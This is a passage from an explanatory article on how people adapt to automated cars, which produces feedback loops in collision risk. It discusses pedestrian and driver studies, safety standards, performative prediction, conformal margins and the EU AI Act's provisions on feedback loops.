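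With better braking, the car is half as likely to fail to stop as it was at launch, yet collisions are three times as frequent. The improvement was still worth making, because it halved the chance of failure while step-outs rose by only 50%. In general, dividing the chance of failure by k reduces collisions only if step-outs rise by a factor of less than k.

An analyst who assumes that step-outs stay at 40 is too pessimistic about the assertive car in the long run, because people become more careful. But the forecast of one collision per 1.25 million km is right at first, while people still step out as if the car will yield, and this early period is the most dangerous in the table.

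A long road test before launch may not catch any of this. A company has to drive about 30 million km without a collision to show with 95 percent confidence that collisions occur no more than once per 10 million km. A small test fleet could finish that distance before most residents had met one of its cars, and would then measure 10 step-outs per 1,000 km rather than 40. Step-outs are frequent enough that the company could notice the change long before it appeared in collision records. In 10,000 km, it would expect about 100 step-outs at the original rate, give or take 10, and 400 at the new one.

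### Why a cautious car could invite people to step out

Game theory gives a reason to expect pedestrians to step out more often in front of automated cars. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver each want to go first, but neither wants a collision. Pedestrians usually give way, even when they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither drunk nor distracted, and it obeys the law, so pedestrians have less reason to wait.

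Suppose a pedestrian values crossing now at 1 and counts a collision as a loss of 50,000. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 5, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, the expected loss is 0.5, so the pedestrian crosses because the car is safer.

The argument assumes that the car has enough room to brake, that people know it will brake, and that they can recognize the car as automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* takes the last of these conditions from Millard-Ball's paper. Recognition is easier when the car has a spinning sensor on its roof, as do those of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

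Millard-Ball mainly predicts slower traffic rather than more collisions. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the paper, describes a future in which people cross city-center streets at will and cars crawl. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or they could welcome the change and design streets for pedestrians. The theory gives a reason to expect λ to rise, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether there will be 12 step-outs or 40.

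### How drivers treat automated cars

The best evidence for the effect comes from drivers who cut in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes just ahead of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of a Waymo and 9.57 meters in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when they compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. Gaps under 10 meters made up 68 percent of cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 52 percent of the others. But gaps under 5 meters, the most dangerous kind, were rarer ahead of a Waymo, at 9.1 percent versus 14.4 percent.

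Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo's caution, because the cars that cut in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo behind them. However, a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, which makes a short gap less risky. The recordings also come from a dataset that Waymo first released in 2021, when far fewer drivers had met its cars, so they can't show what people have learned since. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Mahmassani, 2025) reports that an independent set of recordings contained behavior outside the range found in Waymo's. Models based on this dataset alone may therefore understate how varied and risky real driving is.

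*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports a road experiment for the US highway safety agency NHTSA. Researchers drove a Cadillac on Maryland highways, sometimes with signs identifying it as self-driving. Other drivers stared at the labeled car and took longer to pass it, but rates of cut-ins and tailgating did not differ significantly with and without the signs. Drivers even tailgated less when a sign showed that the automation was on than when it showed that the automation was off. The drives took place in 2019, when self-driving cars were a novelty on those roads, so the results are good evidence about first impressions but not about habits that take months to form.

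In an older simulator study by TRL, a British transport research organization, drivers at a junction pulled into smaller gaps when more of the traffic was automated, but the gaps they accepted were no smaller in front of automated cars than in front of human-driven ones. Nick Reed of TRL suggested in Traffic Technology Today's *TRL study says majority of human drivers do not bully autonomous vehicles* that people found the automated cars hard to recognize or did not yet understand how they behave, and that this could change with exposure.

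People respond to a car's behavior once they can see it. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro et al., 2026) analyzes a simulator experiment in which 50 drivers met three kinds of automated car at an intersection. One kind always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. When neither car clearly had the right of way, the participant went first in 36 of 49 trials with the car that always yielded, 30 of 50 with the one that imitated human drivers, and 3 of 50 with the one that never yielded.

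Much of that difference follows from how the researchers programmed the cars. To study the drivers' own behavior, they fitted a formula that predicts a driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars. In the trials where the automated car went first, participants accelerated earlier when it was the yielding type and held back when it was either of the other two. This shows that drivers adjust within a few seconds, but it doesn't show that they would take more chances after a month of meeting cars that yield.

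### How pedestrians treat them

Evidence about pedestrians comes mostly from surveys. In *Pedestrians’ Perceptions of and Behavioral Responses to Driverless Cars*, Guerra, Dong and Daziano (2023) surveyed 1,003 people around Philadelphia and Seattle. About half felt less safe walking near driverless cars than near ordinary ones, and only about 14 percent felt safer. Each person then chose between crossing mid-block and walking to a traffic light on imaginary streets where none, half or all of the cars were driverless.

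When no cars were driverless, people who jaywalked more than eight times a week had about 5 times the odds of crossing midblock as people who rarely jaywalked. When all cars were driverless, they had about 10 times the odds. The two estimates come from different groups of respondents, and their difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it looks like the effect Millard-Ball predicted, concentrated among people who already take risks. Guerra and colleagues think major changes in behavior may be unlikely.

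*Wait or cross?* (2026) reports similar findings on who might respond, based on virtual-reality videos of automated trucks driving in convoy. People who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps between trucks, and people who trusted the trucks too much saw less risk in crossing. If step-outs increase, the increase may therefore start with a minority. An average from a small pilot would then be misleading, because a few bold pedestrians could account for most of the step-outs.

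*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), a study by a US insurance industry institute, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. This figure includes the effects of whatever road users had learned by then, so it is strong evidence that their adaptation has not made the cars crash more often than human drivers overall. It doesn't show what would happen with many more of the cars on the road.

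Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, but the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in only six of those. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing midblock near a school in Santa Monica. One crash is not enough to tell whether people have changed how they cross.

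No study described here follows the same road users as they gain experience, so none measures learning. The fourfold rise in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the real response could be much smaller.

### When the company changes the car

Waymo has already taken a step like the assertive option in the table. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. Ludwick did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, so this is evidence that the company responded to traffic, but it does not establish the whole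 feedback loop.

Automated cars do not always yield to pedestrians. A Washington Post columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos in one week that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

A prediction about a pedestrian can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the software predicts that someone at the curb will wait, so the car keeps going and the person waits. If Waymo trains its next model on that encounter, the record will support the prediction, although the person might have crossed if the car had slowed. Where cars slow for everyone, more people cross, and the records support yielding. Two cities with similar residents could therefore develop different street habits, and a model trained in either city would be accurate there.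 Moving a model from one city to the other would then be dangerous, even if the roads looked the same.

### What fault trees and safety standards cover

A fault tree, one of the oldest tools of hazard analysis, starts from a harm and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In the example, a collision requires a pedestrian to step out and the car to fail to stop. The car might fail because its cameras miss the person (4 times per million step-outs), its software misjudges the person's path (5 times) or its brakes fail (once). Adding these gives a failure rate of 10 per million step-outs, and multiplying that by the frequency of step-outs gives the collision rate.

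An ordinary fault tree has no loops, so it cannot represent the effect of reliable braking on how often people step out in front of the vehicle. An engineer can rerun the calculation with 40 step-outs instead of 10, but only after learning from another source that the number has changed.

Car makers also follow broader standards such as ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, as when low sun blinds a camera. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them, and aims to reduce both known and unknown hazards. It also covers foreseeable misuse and monitoring after release. A company could therefore list "pedestrians exploit the car's caution" as a known hazardous scenario, but the standard gives no method for calculating how a software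 update would change how often that happens.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI components, including their training data and their monitoring in use. Monitoring should reveal that the car now meets far more pedestrians in the road than its training data contained. Retraining is the natural remedy, and it makes sense if the increase comes from a new school nearby. But if pedestrians are responding to the car's own behavior, retraining can change that behavior and lead them to adapt again.

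UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the most natural place to address the problem. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also requires measurements that check whether the argument still holds once the vehicle is in service. A company could state that its case assumes at most 12 step-outs per 1,000 km and count them every week. As with the FDA's plans for updating medical devices, the protection depends on which test the company commits to. In the example, a company that tracks only the share of step-outs that end in a collision would see no change, because that share stays at one in 100,000.

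### Does existing safety theory already cover adaptation?

Many safety engineers would object that they have studied adaptation for decades. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) described how pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes people at work toward the limits of safe practice. Most small violations have no visible consequence because other safeguards still work. Street crossing fits this description well. Each time someone steps out and the car stops, they save time without apparent harm, and may leave a little less room next time.

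Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that builds on similar ideas. Analysts begin with the harms they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers that act on one another. A controller can be a computer, a person or an organization, and each bases its actions on a model or belief about what it controls. The analysts look for cases where acting, acting too late or failing to act would be unsafe, and work out what could lead to them.

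For the automated car, analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) might identify the unsafe action "pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop" and trace it to the pedestrian's belief that these cars always stop, which comes from the car's earlier behavior. They could then require the car to signal clearly when it cannot stop, or require the company to review, before each update, how close to the car people step out. STPA can therefore find the feedback loop before launch, without any data from the road.

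This reply is right that hazard analysis as a whole does not ignore adaptation, but that does not justify a collision estimate that holds λ fixed. STPA deliberately avoids assigning probabilities, partly because engineers seldom have a sound basis for them when software and people are involved. But a company choosing between better braking and a more assertive car needs to know whether step-outs will rise by half or triple, since better braking would reduce collisions if they rise by half and increase collisions if they triple. Performative prediction provides a way to express that response as a number, although somebody still has to measure it. The stability proofs for adaptive controllers similarly require known limits on how the plant responds.

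### Simulating the car and the street together

An engineer who does not know how people will respond can simulate a range of possible responses. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for long-term unfairness in lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing. Developers specify the design choices they control, such as a loan threshold, and the features of the environment that they don't, such as how far a rejection lowers an applicant's credit score. The program simulates the system and its environment step by step, with each decision changing the population that later decisions apply to. It repeats the simulation for many combinations of settings and ranks the settings by their effect on long-term unfairness.

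The ranking is useful even if no single simulation is accurate. Suppose a company thinks there could be between 10 and 60 step-outs per 1,000 km, and it is choosing between two braking systems, one that fails once in 100,000 uses and one that fails once in 200,000. The collision rate could vary by a factor of up to six depending on how pedestrians behave, but only by a factor of two depending on the brakes. The company would learn more from studying pedestrians than from testing the brakes further.

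Collisions are harder to simulate than loan decisions because they are much rarer. FairSense repeats each simulation until the average is accurate to about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. For a rare event, that accuracy requires about 1,500 occurrences, or 15 billion simulated km at one collision per 10 million km. Simulating how step-outs change and multiplying the result by a separately measured failure rate takes far less computation. The simulated people still follow rules the developers chose, so a response they didn't think of will not appear in any run.

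### Finding out whether the model caused a change

Once the car is in service, the company can see that step-outs have risen, but the cause could be exogenous, such as a warm summer. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard to distinguish exogenous change from change caused by the model's predictions. For some cases, the test replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It groups cases by the value of one feature, labels some groups 1 and the others 0, and swaps the labels at regular intervals. If labeling a group 1 attracts more cases of that kind, the group should grow while it has that label and stop growing after the swap, whereas an increase caused by a warm summer would not follow the swaps.

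In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test detected feedback better when there was more time between swaps, because the feedback had longer to build up. When there was no feedback, the test raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 percent of runs, depending on the setup. Since 20 percent is far above the test's nominal error rate of 1 percent, a company should not rely on a single alarm.

The larger problem for automated cars is that the test requires them to act independently of the model in some cases. A car cannot stop for pedestrians on one street and not on the next just to follow a test schedule. A company could instead alternate between two equally safe braking styles, such as slowing early and gently or later and more firmly, and swap them between districts every few months. This works like the test signals that an adaptive controller needs to learn about the system it controls. If pedestrians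 step out in front of cars more often wherever the gentle style is in use, and less often after it ends, the style is probably the cause. But people walk through more than one district and may take longer than a few months to change their habits, and either would make a real effect harder to see.

### Error margins when people respond strongly

Engineers can also attach a margin of error to each prediction using conformal prediction, a popular method that works with any model. Suppose a car's software predicts how long a pedestrian will take to cross, and engineers compare its predictions with 99 new crossings. If they use the 90th smallest error as the margin, the next crossing time has at least a 90 percent chance of being within that margin of the prediction. The guarantee requires the next crossing to come from the same distribution as the 99, and feedback can break this condition.

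In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study when a conformal prediction guarantee can hold for a performatively stable model. They measure feedback by L, the maximum change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model. Suppose a model predicts that a share θ of the people at the curb will step out, and the share who do is a + Lθ. The stable prediction is then a/(1 − L). If engineers misjudge a by 0.01, this prediction is off by 0.02 when L = 0.5 and by 0.1 when L = 0.9. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so to match the accuracy they would get without feedback, engineers need about 4 times as much data when L = 0.5 and 100 times as much when L = 0.9.

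When L is 1 or more, no amount of data is enough for a guarantee that covers every possible response. Suppose that when the model predicts 50 percent, people step out 50.1 percent of the time in one city and 49.9 percent in another. Retraining leads to a prediction near 100 percent in the first city and near 0 in the second. But after 1,000 encounters at a prediction of 50 percent, engineers would expect 501 step-outs in the first city and 499 in the second, and chance alone typically moves the count by 16. They therefore cannot tell which city they are in or rule out either outcome. More data would let them distinguish these two cities, but not two others with a small enough difference. The only margin that is always safe includes both outcomes, so it is too wide to be useful.

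This is a worst-case result, so a useful margin may still exist on a particular street where L is above 1. When L is below 1, the remedy is to retrain until the model is nearly stable and then calibrate the margin on new data. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested this method on the Kaggle credit records with simulated manipulation. As manipulation increased, margins calibrated on old records fell well below their 90 percent target. The new method stayed close to the target by using wider margins.

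This guarantee is helpful for a car but much too weak to replace a hazard analysis. It applies only after people have settled into new habits. A 90 percent margin is also far less reliable than safety requires. Even without feedback, engineers would need at least 99,999 calibration cases to get a finite margin that fails at most once in 100,000 times.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with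 suitable measures.

The requirement on feedback loops fits some cases in this field better than others. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a lending model that updates itself from defaults it helped cause is close to what the article describes. It is less clear whether a bank that fits a separate new model every quarter has a system that "continues to learn". The requirement fits the pedestrian example poorly, because pedestrians can learn while the car's software stays the same, and stopping for someone in the road is not a biased output. The more general duty of resilience is more relevant there, but it does not require developers to estimate how people will respond.

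Article 15(4) also does not apply directly to automated cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

The Act originally set a start date of August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. On that timetable, Article 15(4) does not yet bind lenders or makers of medical devices in December 2026.
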